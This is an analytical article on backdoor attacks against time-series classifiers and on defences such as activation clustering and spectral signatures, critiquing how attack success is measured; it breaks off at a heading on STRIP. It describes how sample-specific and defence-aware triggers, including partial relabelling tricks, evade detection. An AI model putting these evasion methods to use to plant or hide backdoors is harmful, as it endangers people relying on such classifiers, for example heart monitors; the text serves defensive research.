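# Backdoor defences for time-series classifiers and whether generated triggers survive them

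## Backdoors in time-series classifiers and how a defence is judged

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker, the model gives the attacker's answer. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers and later applied them to time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as heart traces, household power use or wrist movements. The defences in the early tests on time series also came from image work, and several of them assume that the trigger is the same in every input. Newer attacks compute a different trigger for each series, and their designers report that these defences then fail. The strength of that evidence depends on what resources the defender had and how the testers measured success.

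### Classifying a time series

The ECG5000 dataset, for example, contains 5,000 heartbeats from a 20-hour electrocardiogram of one patient with severe congestive heart failure. The recording comes from PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, which contains long recordings from 15 people. Each heartbeat is a row of 140 numbers. ScaDS's *Long Short-Term Memory models for ECG data*, a teaching notebook that uses the dataset, describes five labels, one for normal beats (the majority) and four for different kinds of abnormal beat. A classifier learns from labelled beats and then predicts labels for new ones.

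*Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that takes a series of T time steps in M channels and outputs K probabilities, one for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The ECG5000 dataset has T = 140, M = 1 and K = 5. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one series is −log of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. This loss measures correctness only against the label, so an attacker who can change labels can change what the network learns.

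The backdoor tests mostly use three types of network. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series, applying the same weights at every time step. A recurrent network processes the series step by step and carries an internal state from each step to the next. In this field, a residual network is a convolutional network with shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

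### The dataset archives

Nearly all the data in these tests comes from a few public archives. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with 16 datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes its growth to 128 datasets, all univariate (one channel). Bagnall, Dau and colleagues released the University of East Anglia's archive of 30 multivariate (several-channel) datasets in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018). It stayed at 30 until Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues enlarged it to 133 classification problems and renamed it Multiverse in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026). Mustafa Baydogan assembled the older MTS archive, which has 12 multivariate datasets. Bagnall and colleagues found it useful but criticised its datasets as very small, not independent of one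 another and unrepresentative of many important problems.

The criticism matters here because *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested its attack, TSBA, which generates triggers with a neural network, on eight UCR datasets and five from the MTS archive. One of the five, KickvsPunch, has 26 series in total, and BirdChicken, from the UCR archive, has 40.

Small test sets also make small differences hard to interpret. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, used the Epilepsy dataset, for which six healthy volunteers wore a wrist motion sensor while they walked, ran, sawed or mimicked a seizure. Huang and colleagues trained on 220 of the 275 series, which leaves at most 55 for testing, so one series changes a percentage score by almost two points.

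The choice of datasets can also make a method look better than it is. Dau and colleagues showed this with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. They picked 20 UCR datasets on which it beat the standard comparison every time. Over the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on 66. Nothing suggests that the designers of backdoor attacks chose their datasets in this way, but a result on eight or thirteen datasets is much weaker evidence than the size of the archives might suggest.

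### What the attacker does and what the defender holds

In what follows, x is an ordinary series, y is its true label and x′ is the same series with a trigger added. A model f has a working backdoor if f(x) = y and f(x′) = t, where t is the target class, the label the attacker wants. With heartbeats, the attacker might choose "normal" as the target so that a dangerous rhythm doesn't set off an alarm. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by adding triggers to some of the training series and relabelling those series as t. During ordinary training, the network then learns to associate the trigger with t because doing so lowers its loss.

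The poison rate is the share of training series that carry the trigger. Jiang and colleagues set it at 10%. They trained on nine tenths of each dataset at a time, so 10% means about 450 heartbeats in ECG5000 and two series in KickvsPunch.

A fixed trigger is the same pattern in every attacked series, for example a short burst at the start. A sample-specific trigger is computed separately for each series. A generated trigger is a sample-specific trigger computed by a trained neural network, as in TSBA. FreqBack, an attack by Huang and colleagues, also uses sample-specific triggers, but it optimises the change to each series directly.

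The victim's options for defence depend on how the backdoor gets into the model. In the supplied-model setting (TSBA-A in the TSBA paper), the attacker trains the model and hands it over, perhaps as a free download. The victim has the finished model but not the training data. Jiang and colleagues assume that the victim also has some validation data of its own that the attacker has never seen. Huang and colleagues consider only this setting. Their attacker is a firm that has complete control over training and either trains models for clients or offers them ready-made.

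In the poisoned-data setting (TSBA-B), the attacker only inserts altered series into data on which the victim later trains. The victim holds the training data, runs the training and owns the resulting model, but may lack data it knows to be clean. A validation set drawn at random from the same collection will contain triggered series at roughly the same rate as the training set, so a defence that needs clean examples must get them elsewhere.

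In either setting, the attacker must also be able to alter the signal when the model is in use, because the backdoor does nothing until the signal contains a trigger. If the trigger is generated, the attacker must keep the generator and run it on each series they attack.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Jiang and colleagues call their triggers adaptive because a generator produces a pattern to suit each input series. In computer security more generally, an adaptive attack is one designed to get past a defence the attacker knows. The first kind can be called sample-specific and the second defence-aware. An attack can be one without being the other, since a fixed trigger could be tuned against a known detector, and a generator can produce a new trigger for every series without information about any defence.

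The published claims about generated triggers mostly concern sample-specific attacks. TSBA trains its generator only to lower the classifier's loss on the target class, subject to a cap on the size of the change. FreqBack's objective adds terms for the size of the trigger and for the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. Neither objective includes a term for defences, and Huang and colleagues applied defences to FreqBack only after the attack was complete.

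When a defence fails against one of these attacks, it probably relied on something the attack happens to lack, such as a constant pattern. The failure reveals a real weakness, but it does not measure what a determined attacker could do. Likewise, a defence that stops TSBA has passed a milder test than the word "adaptive" suggests. The difference between these attacks and a determined attacker's should be largest in the supplied-model setting, where an attacker who knows the defence can write it into the training objective.

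### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of series without a trigger that a model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test series to which it gives the attacker's label. Attack designers want both to be high. *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), for instance, reports that its TimeTrojan attack mostly reached an ASR of 100% without affecting CA. A defender wants to lower ASR and keep CA unchanged.

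Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 heartbeats, 600 normal and 400 abnormal. The model labels 930 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy (CA) is 93%. The attacker's target label is "normal". The testers add the trigger to the 400 abnormal beats, and the model now labels 380 of them normal, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%.

The 95% ASR includes errors that the model would make without a backdoor, since an unattacked model also misclassifies some beats as the target class. If an unattacked model classifies 30 of the same 400 beats as normal, or 7.5%, the backdoor accounts for the other 87.5 percentage points. A defence that lowers ASR to 8% has therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. Reaching zero would require a better classifier than the unattacked model.

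The attack success rate also depends on which series the testers count. If they had added the trigger to all 1,000 beats, the total would have included the 600 that were already normal. A model with no backdoor that recognises 590 of those and mislabels 30 abnormal beats as normal would then have an "attack success rate" of 62%.

Two-class problems are the most exposed to this, and eight of the thirteen datasets that Jiang and colleagues used have two classes. On KickvsPunch, unattacked models reached an accuracy of only 51% to 54%. If their errors fall evenly on both classes, they already give the target label to nearly half of the series from the other class. Jiang and colleagues define ASR as the share of poisoned test samples that the model assigns to the target class. This definition does not specify whether series already in that class count. Their simplest fixed trigger had an ASR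 of 48% to 52% on BirdChicken, also a two-class dataset. If ASR includes series from the target class and the classes are equal in size, a model without a backdoor would score about the same. If ASR excludes those series, the trigger worked about half the time.

Huang and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their main tests by giving each triggered series a random target other than its true label. An unattacked model with accuracy a on K classes then hits the target by chance in (1 − a)/(K − 1) of cases, because it must misclassify the series and its wrong answer must match a label drawn at random from the other K − 1. On their gesture dataset UWave, which has eight classes and an average accuracy of 78.6% before any attack, the rate is about 3%. They also ran tests with one target class for all series. On Epilepsy, the percentages in those tests (76.2, 92.9, 97.6) are fractions of 42, not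 55, so they seem to have left out series that were already in the target class.

For sample-specific triggers, testers should run the unattacked model on the triggered series as well as the plain ones. A generator that has learned to push a classifier's output towards the target may produce changes, called adversarial perturbations, that mislead any similar classifier, with or without a backdoor. Removing the backdoor would not remove that part of the trigger's effect, so testers who had not measured it could mistake a successful repair for a failure.

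ASR also means little without CA. In the hospital example, a defence that damaged the model until it gave every beat the same abnormal label would bring ASR to 0%. If 150 of the 1,000 beats really had that label, CA would be 15%, too low for the model to be useful. Attacks can also damage CA. Huang and colleagues found that TSBA reached an ASR of 96.2% against a convolutional network on the dataset ElectricDevices, but the network's accuracy on clean series fell from 60.5% to 29.2%. A victim who checked the model on their own data would probably have rejected it for its low accuracy.

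The attack itself can lower CA, so a defended model's CA can be compared with that of the attacked model or that of a model that was never attacked. In TSBA's poisoned-data tests, the gap between these two reference models averaged about five points, which is large enough to make a mediocre repair look harmless if testers compare it only with the attacked model.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can step in at four points, and the two attack settings do not leave all of them open.

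| Stage | What the defence examines or changes | Supplied-model setting | Poisoned-data setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training series and their labels | Not available to the victim | Available |
| During training | The training procedure | Not available to the victim | Available |
| On the finished model | The model's weights and outputs, often with the help of clean series | Available, with the victim's own validation data | Available, though clean series may be lacking |
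| At prediction time | Each incoming series and the model's response to it | Available | Available |

Defences before training try to find and remove the poisoned series. Some first train a provisional model on the suspect data and look for unusual groups in its internal representations. These still count as defences before training because the deployed model is trained only on the remaining data. Defences during training work with data that may be poisoned and change the training procedure to keep the network from learning the link between trigger and target. Defences after training either check the finished model for signs of a backdoor or try to remove one by pruning neurons or training the model further.

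The early tests against sample-specific triggers cover little of this range. Jiang and colleagues tried three defences, and Huang and colleagues named three, two of which Jiang and colleagues had also tried. All of them act on the finished model. That is a natural choice in the supplied-model setting, but in the poisoned-data setting it leaves out defences that use the training data, which is the victim's main advantage.

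CA and ASR are not enough to judge a defence that can refuse to classify a suspicious series at prediction time. Every clean series it rejects also counts against it, whatever label the model would have given that series. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so a monitor that wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary beats would raise about a thousand false alarms per patient per day.

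## How sample-specific triggers are made for time series

How well a defence works depends partly on what the trigger looks like. The first triggers for time series copied those used on images. BadNets, the earliest backdoor attack on image classifiers, stamped a small checkerboard onto pictures of handwritten digits. According to Jiang and colleagues, it reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% with a tenth of the training images poisoned. Similar triggers worked much less well when they tried them on time series, which is their main argument for generating triggers instead.

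### Fixed patterns on short signals

A heartbeat in ECG5000 has only 140 values, which leaves little room to hide a pattern. Jiang and colleagues tried two image-style triggers, each of which sets 5% of the time steps (seven in a heartbeat) alternately to the highest and lowest values of the series. One puts this pattern at the start, and the other covers existing peaks or troughs. A third trigger imitates the hum that mains electricity leaves in heart recordings. It runs along the whole series at 10% of the difference between the signal's highest and lowest values.

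Over 13 datasets and three types of network, the pattern at the start reached an ASR of 42.5% to 62.4%. Covering peaks instead raised ASR by 1.6 points on average but lowered clean accuracy (CA) by 2.5 points. The hum reached an ASR of 64.3% to 80.6%. Jiang and colleagues think that a signal's ordinary peaks and troughs obscure a short, steep pattern, and that a smooth change along the whole series is easier for a network to pick up.

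Dong, Sun and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order with the same kinds of trigger in *TrojanTime*. Their attacker has a trained model but not the data it was trained on, and continues training it on unrelated series, altered so that the model recognises all its classes in them. The average ASR was 86.3% for a fixed pattern and 90.3% for a random pattern, but only 66% to 67% for three versions of the hum.

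Some of these successes don't show a working backdoor. On the dataset TwoPatterns, one network had an ASR of 100% with every trigger, but its accuracy fell each time from 100% to 25.9%, which suggests that it had simply begun to give every series the target label. Other successes look like real backdoors. On ECG5000, a convolutional network called InceptionTime reached an ASR of 100% with the fixed pattern, while its CA fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. Jiang and colleagues never got an ASR above 56.1% with their fixed patterns on that dataset.

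The number of triggered examples may explain much of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training series, whereas Dong and colleagues trained on a triggered copy of every series. Huang and colleagues poisoned half of the training data, using a fixed short segment of random noise as the trigger for each target label. The average ASR of this trigger ranged from 44.8% on UWave to 86.4% on ElectricDevices. Fixed patterns can therefore work on time series, though unreliably, and they probably need more poisoned data than on images.

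### TSBA: training a generator and a classifier together

TSBA uses two networks, a classifier f and a generator g. The generator takes a series x and outputs a change of the same length. The attack limits that change at every time step to 10% of the signal's amplitude and adds it to the series:

x′ = x + clip(g(x))

Jiang and colleagues first train the classifier alone on clean series, which they call a warm start. An untrained classifier gives almost random outputs, so a generator could learn nothing from it about which changes push a series towards the target class.

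The two networks then train alternately. Each round first updates the generator's weights to lower −log f_t(x′), where f_t(x′) is the classifier's probability for the target class t. The generator then makes new triggers for the poisoned tenth of the training set, and the classifier trains on those poisoned series, labelled t, together with all the clean ones, including the originals of the poisoned series. By the next round, the classifier already responds slightly to the triggers, so the generator can strengthen the features that cause this response. BadNets, by contrast, fixes its trigger before training starts, so the classifier has to learn a trigger that doesn't adapt to it.

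Jiang and colleagues say that TSBA uses generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a discriminator network is trained to distinguish generated data from real data, and the generator is trained to produce data that the discriminator classifies as real. The published algorithm has no discriminator. It trains the generator and the classifier only on classification losses, and both networks' losses fall when the classifier assigns triggered series to the target class. No loss term favours realistic signals, so only the 10% limit keeps the trigger inconspicuous. In practice, the triggers were much smaller than the limit, averaging 2.1% of the amplitude (measured as a root mean square). A generator trained against a discriminator might produce triggers that are harder to detect.

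In the supplied-model setting, TSBA reached an attack success rate of 100% in 19 of 39 combinations of dataset and network and averaged 98.2% in the other 20. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.4 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when attack success rate and clean accuracy were best on the validation data. If they also reported their results on that data, the figures are slightly too high.

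In the poisoned-data setting, the attacker first trains a generator with a classifier of their own, then uses it to alter a tenth of the victim's training series. The victim then trains a new network, which the generator can no longer influence. ASR averaged 81.6%, ranging from 69.4% to 94.0%, which was roughly eight points higher than the simple hum's average of about 74% under the same conditions. Jiang and colleagues state that TSBA beat the hum in every experiment, but on the KickvsPunch dataset the hum was ahead by less than a point with two of the three networks. The generator's clearer advantage is that its changes are about a fifth the size of the hum.

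### One generator for many datasets

Jiang and colleagues also trained a slightly larger generator on ten other UCR datasets together, choosing series and a target class at random in each round. They used it to poison the 13 datasets of the main experiment, none of which were in its training data. On data with several channels, it altered each channel separately. The average ASR was about 80%, less than two points below that of generators trained on the dataset under attack, and CA was usually slightly higher.

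An attacker could therefore prepare a generator without any data from the victim's field. The victim's network learns one rule from a few hundred relabelled series, or as few as two in the smallest datasets, and applies it to new triggers. The triggers must therefore share a feature that the network can recognise, despite their different shapes, unless they would also mislead a clean network. Defences that search for one fixed pattern will miss this shared feature, but it may still appear in the network's internal representations.

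### TimeTrojan: searching for each trigger

TimeTrojan, the attack in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, designs triggers by solving an optimisation problem with several goals and constraints, without a generator network. *BadTime* (2025), which presents an attack on forecasting models, describes TimeTrojan as having two steps. It first uses the classifier's gradients, which show how strongly each time step affects the target class's score, to choose where to put the trigger. It then tunes the trigger by differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third, and retains whichever scores better.

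Evolutionary search needs very many trials. Huang and colleagues measured how long each of three attacks on BiRNN, a recurrent network, took to make triggers for the whole training set.

| Dataset | Time steps | Training series | TSBA | TimeTrojan | FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 30 | 242 | 19.4 s | 7,690.8 s (2.1 hours) | 3.5 s |
| Epilepsy | 206 | 220 | 13.2 s | 44,233.2 s (12.3 hours) | 12.2 s |
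| UWave | 315 | 352 | 28.2 s | 123,027.5 s (34.2 hours) | 18.9 s |

On UWave, TimeTrojan needed almost six minutes per series. TSBA finished in under half a minute each time and was only a second slower than FreqBack on Epilepsy, so Huang and colleagues' own figures don't support their criticism that TSBA is also computationally demanding. Once trained, a generator produces a trigger in a single pass, whereas FreqBack has to optimise a new one for each series, which usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

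TimeTrojan was slow but effective. Huang and colleagues tested it on three small datasets, with a random target label for each series, and its average attack success rate was 100% on Climate, 95.7% on RacketSports and 89.5% on Epilepsy. FreqBack's rates were 96.3%, 93.1% and 94.2%, in the same order. On RacketSports, TimeTrojan lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 76.1%, while FreqBack lowered it to 81.6%.

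### FreqBack and the frequency heatmap

Any time series can be written as a sum of waves, from slow ones that rise and fall once over its whole length to fast ones that alternate from one time step to the next. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave a series contains. FreqBack uses the transform to find which waves affect a classifier's output.

Huang and colleagues add a small wave u_k of frequency k to every clean series and measure how much the classifier's loss rises:

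S_k = average over all series of [loss(f(x + λu_k), y) − loss(f(x), y)]

λ sets the size of the wave. A large S_k means that a little extra signal at frequency k is enough to disturb the classifier. The values of S_k for all frequencies and channels form the frequency heatmap. The calculation requires one prediction for each combination of series, frequency and channel. On UWave, this meant 352 × 315 × 3, or about 333,000, predictions, which took 6.5 of the 18.9 seconds.

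In the heatmaps, recurrent networks reacted most to low frequencies, while convolutional and self-attention networks reacted most to middle and high ones. (Self-attention networks weight the parts of a series by their relevance to one another.) The older attacks ignored these differences. For example, TSBA's triggers against BiRNN, a recurrent network, consisted mainly of middle and high frequencies, even though BiRNN is sensitive to low ones.

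FreqBack describes the trigger by its spectrum p, the amount of each wave that it contains, and adjusts p by gradient descent to lower a sum of three terms:

- the classifier's loss on the triggered series, measured against the target label
- the squared distance between p and the heatmap, which draws the trigger towards the frequencies that disturb the model
- the size of the trigger, both as a spectrum and as a signal

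The classifier then trains on clean and triggered series, and the attack repeats the cycle, generating new triggers for the updated model. With random target labels, FreqBack's average attack success rate was between 91.1% and 99.0% on the eight datasets. Huang and colleagues poisoned half the training data, which they describe as an ideal situation for the attacker.

The FreqBack paper identifies the mismatch between triggers and sensitive frequencies as the root cause of the older attacks' poor results, but its ablation, which removes one part of the method at a time, supports this only weakly. Removing the heatmap term changed the attack success rate (ASR) by less than three points on all seven datasets tested, and slightly raised it on three of them. The heatmap helped most on UWave, where FreqBack reached 88.2% without it and 91.1% with it. On the same dataset, triggers from projected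 gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of making adversarial perturbations, reached 62.0%. Most of FreqBack's lead over PGD must therefore come from something else, perhaps from optimising the spectrum or from replacing PGD's strict limit on size with a softer penalty.

FreqBack also optimises each trigger against the backdoored model, with the target label in the loss, so its triggers may partly work as adversarial perturbations. Huang and colleagues don't report results for the same procedure on the original, clean model. Jiang and colleagues didn't try TSBA's triggers on clean models either.

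### One target class or random targets

TSBA did well when Huang and colleagues gave all triggered series the same target class, as in its original design, but it did badly in their main tests, which used random target labels.

The table gives the average ASR over five networks. The third column gives the highest ASR that any generator could be expected to reach when targets are random and it isn't given them.

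| Dataset | Classes | Limit without knowledge of the target | TSBA, random targets | TSBA, one target | FreqBack, random targets | FreqBack, one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 2 | 100% | 78.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 50% | 41.8% | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Climate | 3 | 50% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Stock | 3 | 50% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
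| Epilepsy | 4 | 33.3% | 22.9% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| RacketSports | 4 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 95.1% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 16.7% | 14.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| UWave | 8 | 14.3% | 11.8% | 99.0% | 91.1% | 97.1% |

TSBA's generator receives only the series x, so it always makes the same trigger for the same series, and the classifier always gives the same answer. If the tester draws the target at random from the K − 1 wrong classes, that answer matches the target at most 1/(K − 1) of the time on average. TSBA's results stay just below this limit on most of the datasets. Eye is the one dataset on which TSBA still did fairly well. It has only two classes, so the target is always the other class, and the generator can determine it by identifying the true class.

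Huang and colleagues attribute TSBA's failure with random targets to the generator's limited information about the target. That explanation is sufficient, and the frequency mismatch adds little to it. FreqBack avoids this problem because its loss for each trigger includes the target label. A generator that received the target as a second input could in principle avoid it too. The random-label scores therefore don't measure how dangerous TSBA is when an attacker wants one particular answer, such as "normal" for every heartbeat.

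With one target class, the two attacks have similar ASRs, though TSBA's is higher on UWave. They differ more in CA. On Epilepsy, the unattacked networks averaged 94.9%, those attacked with FreqBack 94.2% and those attacked with TSBA 80.4%. But TSBA was designed for a poison rate of 10%, and in Jiang and colleagues' own tests at that rate it reduced accuracy far less.

### Newer generators

Few new generators for classifiers appeared in 2025 and 2026, because most recent work on backdoors in time series concerns forecasting, the prediction of future values. *TimeGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for forecasting models, lists only TimeTrojan, TSBA and FreqBack as earlier attacks on classifiers. *Mind the Intention* (2026) also describes a shift from classification to forecasting. Forecasting attacks have their own generators, such as the one in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026), which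 computes a trigger from the values just before it and from the correlations between channels.

The exception is *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025), which attacks movement sensors. The attacker alters the sensor readings on their way to an online service that classifies them. The trigger generator is built like an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, but it outputs a trigger instead of a copy of the input. Its loss combines the classifier's error against the target label with the squared size of the trigger.

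Chathoth and Lee's triggers are adversarial perturbations, although they call the method a backdoor attack. The attacker never changes the classifier f or its training data, so f has no hidden behaviour to remove. The attack is also less "black-box" than the paper's title suggests, because training the generator as published uses gradients of a loss on f's output, and an attacker would normally need access to the model to compute them.

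On three datasets, one for recognising people by their walk and two for recognising activities, the generator made unmodified classifiers give the target label in 91% to 98% of cases. TSBA's attack success rates in the supplied-model setting are only slightly higher. The figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets and limits on trigger size differ, but they make it plausible that a good part of TSBA's success would remain if the classifier had no backdoor.

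Chathoth and Lee also tested targets that depend on the true class, so that a series from class 0 should receive label 1, one from class 1 label 2, and so on. The generator succeeded in 93% to 95% of cases. It too received only the series, but it could infer the target from the signal, which TSBA's generator couldn't do when Huang and colleagues drew the labels at random.

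## Defences that look for poisoned data, inputs or models

Some detection methods don't depend on the trigger looking the same in every input. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine a network's internal representations of its training data and don't assume that a single trigger works on every input, although their original papers tested them on fixed triggers. STRIP and Neural Cleanse explicitly make that assumption. STRIP measures how the network's output responds when the defender disturbs an input, and Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that sends all inputs to the same class.

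### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. In a road-sign classifier, an ordinary picture labelled as a speed limit has the features of a speed-limit sign, while a poisoned picture with the same label has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. The two pictures should therefore produce different outputs (activations) in the network's last hidden layer, which feeds the final classification.

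The defender trains a provisional network on the suspect data and then takes each class in turn:

1. Run every training sample with that label through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Reduce the activations to about ten numbers per sample with independent component analysis, because distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
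3. Split the samples into two groups with k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The fourth step is the difficult one because k-means also splits clean data into two groups. Chen and colleagues propose three tests, the simplest of which compares the groups' sizes. In their experiments, clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 15/85. The second test uses the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The third test trains a new network without the suspect group, then uses it to classify that group. The new network assigns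 most poisoned samples to their source class. This test was the most reliable, but it requires a second round of training.

In a set of handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the network's representations of the images separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw images reached 58.6%, so the method's accuracy depends on those representations.

This reasoning doesn't require the triggers to look alike. TSBA's changes are small, so a poisoned heartbeat keeps most of the shape of its source class, which the network has learned to distinguish from the target class. Chen and colleagues mention that an attacker could get round their method by perturbing each input separately so that it activates the network like a member of the target class. They thought this unattractive because the attacker would lose the convenience of a fixed key, such as a sticker,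 and would need sophisticated access at prediction time, but an attacker who uses a trigger generator accepts these drawbacks.

Triggers that would also fool a clean network are harder to detect. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, a 2022 paper, describes patterns that act like triggers on image models nobody has poisoned. Silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped so much that activation clustering couldn't tell the sets apart. The retraining test would probably fail too. If a trigger works as an adversarial perturbation, the new network also gives the removed samples the target label, so the test wrongly classes them as clean. Nobody has reported how TSBA's triggers act on clean models, so it is unclear how far this applies to them.

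A high poison rate can defeat the size test whatever the trigger looks like. Suppose that a tenth of all training series carry a trigger and the target label, as in TSBA's poisoned-data setting, that the K classes are equally large, and that the poisoned series all come from other classes. Poisoned series then make up 0.1/(0.1 + 1/K) of the target class, which is 17% with two classes, 33% with five and 44% with eight, and a 44/56 split looks like a clean class. A separate problem arises with very small datasets such as KickvsPunch, which has only about a dozen training series per class, so reducing each to ten numbers simplifies almost nothing.

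### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clustering with a score for each sample. Let R(x) be the network's representation of x, and R̄ the average representation of all samples with the same label. The defender finds v, the direction in which the representations of that class vary most, and computes

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

A small group that lies far from the rest stretches the class in its direction, so v points roughly towards the group and its members get high scores. If ε is the largest share of poison that the defender expects, the method removes the highest-scoring fraction 1.5ε of samples from every class, then trains a new network on the rest. With ε = 10%, each class loses 15% of its samples even if the data is clean.

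Tran and colleagues prove when this works. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean representations of clean and poisoned samples, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The scores separate the groups reliably if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With 10% poison, the means must be at least √60, or about 7.7, standard deviations apart. With 1% poison, they must be at least about 24.5 standard deviations apart. Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant, and the method may work with less separation, but it still needs more separation when the poison is rarer.

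Because the condition concerns averages, the method can still work against sample-specific triggers, which may scatter the poisoned representations and so raise σ², if they move the representations far enough in a common direction. A backdoor doesn't require clean and poisoned representations to separate, since the final layer can assign both to the target class even if they coincide. Researchers have observed this separation in trained networks, but an attacker can try to remove it.

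Tran and colleagues tested their defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They needed only 250 poisoned images to make a network misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. After they removed suspect images and retrained the network, that rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Some of their triggers were single altered pixels. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned representations separate poorly, so the defence's success probably depends on the network and the statistic used.

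The method did much worse in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which describes an attack whose poisoned images contain no visible trigger. In that test, 100 of 800 images were poisoned. The defence was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned ones.

### Image attacks that hide the separation

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested two sample-specific attacks, ISSBA and Dynamic, alongside fixed triggers. They added 150 poisoned images to the CIFAR-10 training data, about 0.3% of the total, and retrained the network after each defence removed the images it flagged. SPECTRE, a later defence, also looks for outlying representations but uses more robust statistics. The silhouette score in the table compares the true groups of clean and poisoned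 images, so it measures the separation a defence could exploit.

| Attack | Trigger | Silhouette score | ASR without defence | After activation clustering | After spectral signatures | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 0.47 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Blend | Fixed, faint, over the whole image | 0.26 | 89.0% | 87.8% | 58.6% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA | Sample-specific | 0.39 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
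| Dynamic | Sample-specific | 0.44 | 97.5% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 7.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Defence-aware version of Blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | Defence-aware, several patches | 0.09 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% | 94.8% |

The sample-specific triggers separated more clearly than the fixed Blend trigger, and SPECTRE stopped both of them. Activation clustering removed no ISSBA images, even though the silhouette score of 0.39 indicates that they were separated. It also missed the fixed Blend trigger. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images, activation clustering found 95.7% of the Dynamic samples but still none of the ISSBA samples.

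A high detection rate doesn't guarantee a clean model. Spectral signatures removed 87.8% of the Dynamic samples, leaving about 18 images, but the retrained network still had an ASR of 72.4%. The same method removed only 63.5% of the ISSBA samples, yet ASR fell to 1.1%. A defence that works on one dataset can also fail on another. On a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs, SPECTRE detected every BadNets sample but none of the Dynamic or Blend samples.

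Qi and colleagues' defence-aware attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, reduce the separation without requiring control over training. The attacker adds the trigger to a set of images but relabels only some of them as the target class. Because the rest keep their true labels, the trigger alone doesn't predict the target class, and the network has to combine it with the rest of the image. This weakens the backdoor, so the attacker compensates with faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger at prediction time. In Adaptive-Blend, each triggered training image contains a random half of the trigger's 16 pieces, and half of these images keep their true labels.

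In an ablation by Qi and colleagues, varied triggers did little to hide the poison unless the attacker also changed the labelling. With the varied, weakened triggers but without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned samples and the retrained network's ASR was 9.1%. With both, SPECTRE removed 6.9% and ASR stayed at 69.0%. TSBA, as published, varies the trigger but relabels all of its poisoned series.

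TSBA also poisons a far larger share of the training data, at 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their attacks became noticeably easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images, or 2% of the training data. Their result is for images rather than time series, but it suggests that methods based on internal representations should have a fair chance against TSBA in the poisoned-data setting.

Other attacks on image models use a training loss that rewards overlap between clean and poisoned representations, and Qi and colleagues report that some of these attacks make the two groups indistinguishable. The attacker must control training to do this, which is possible only in the supplied-model setting, where the victim can't use activation clustering or spectral signatures anyway.

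### STRIP and the effect of blending

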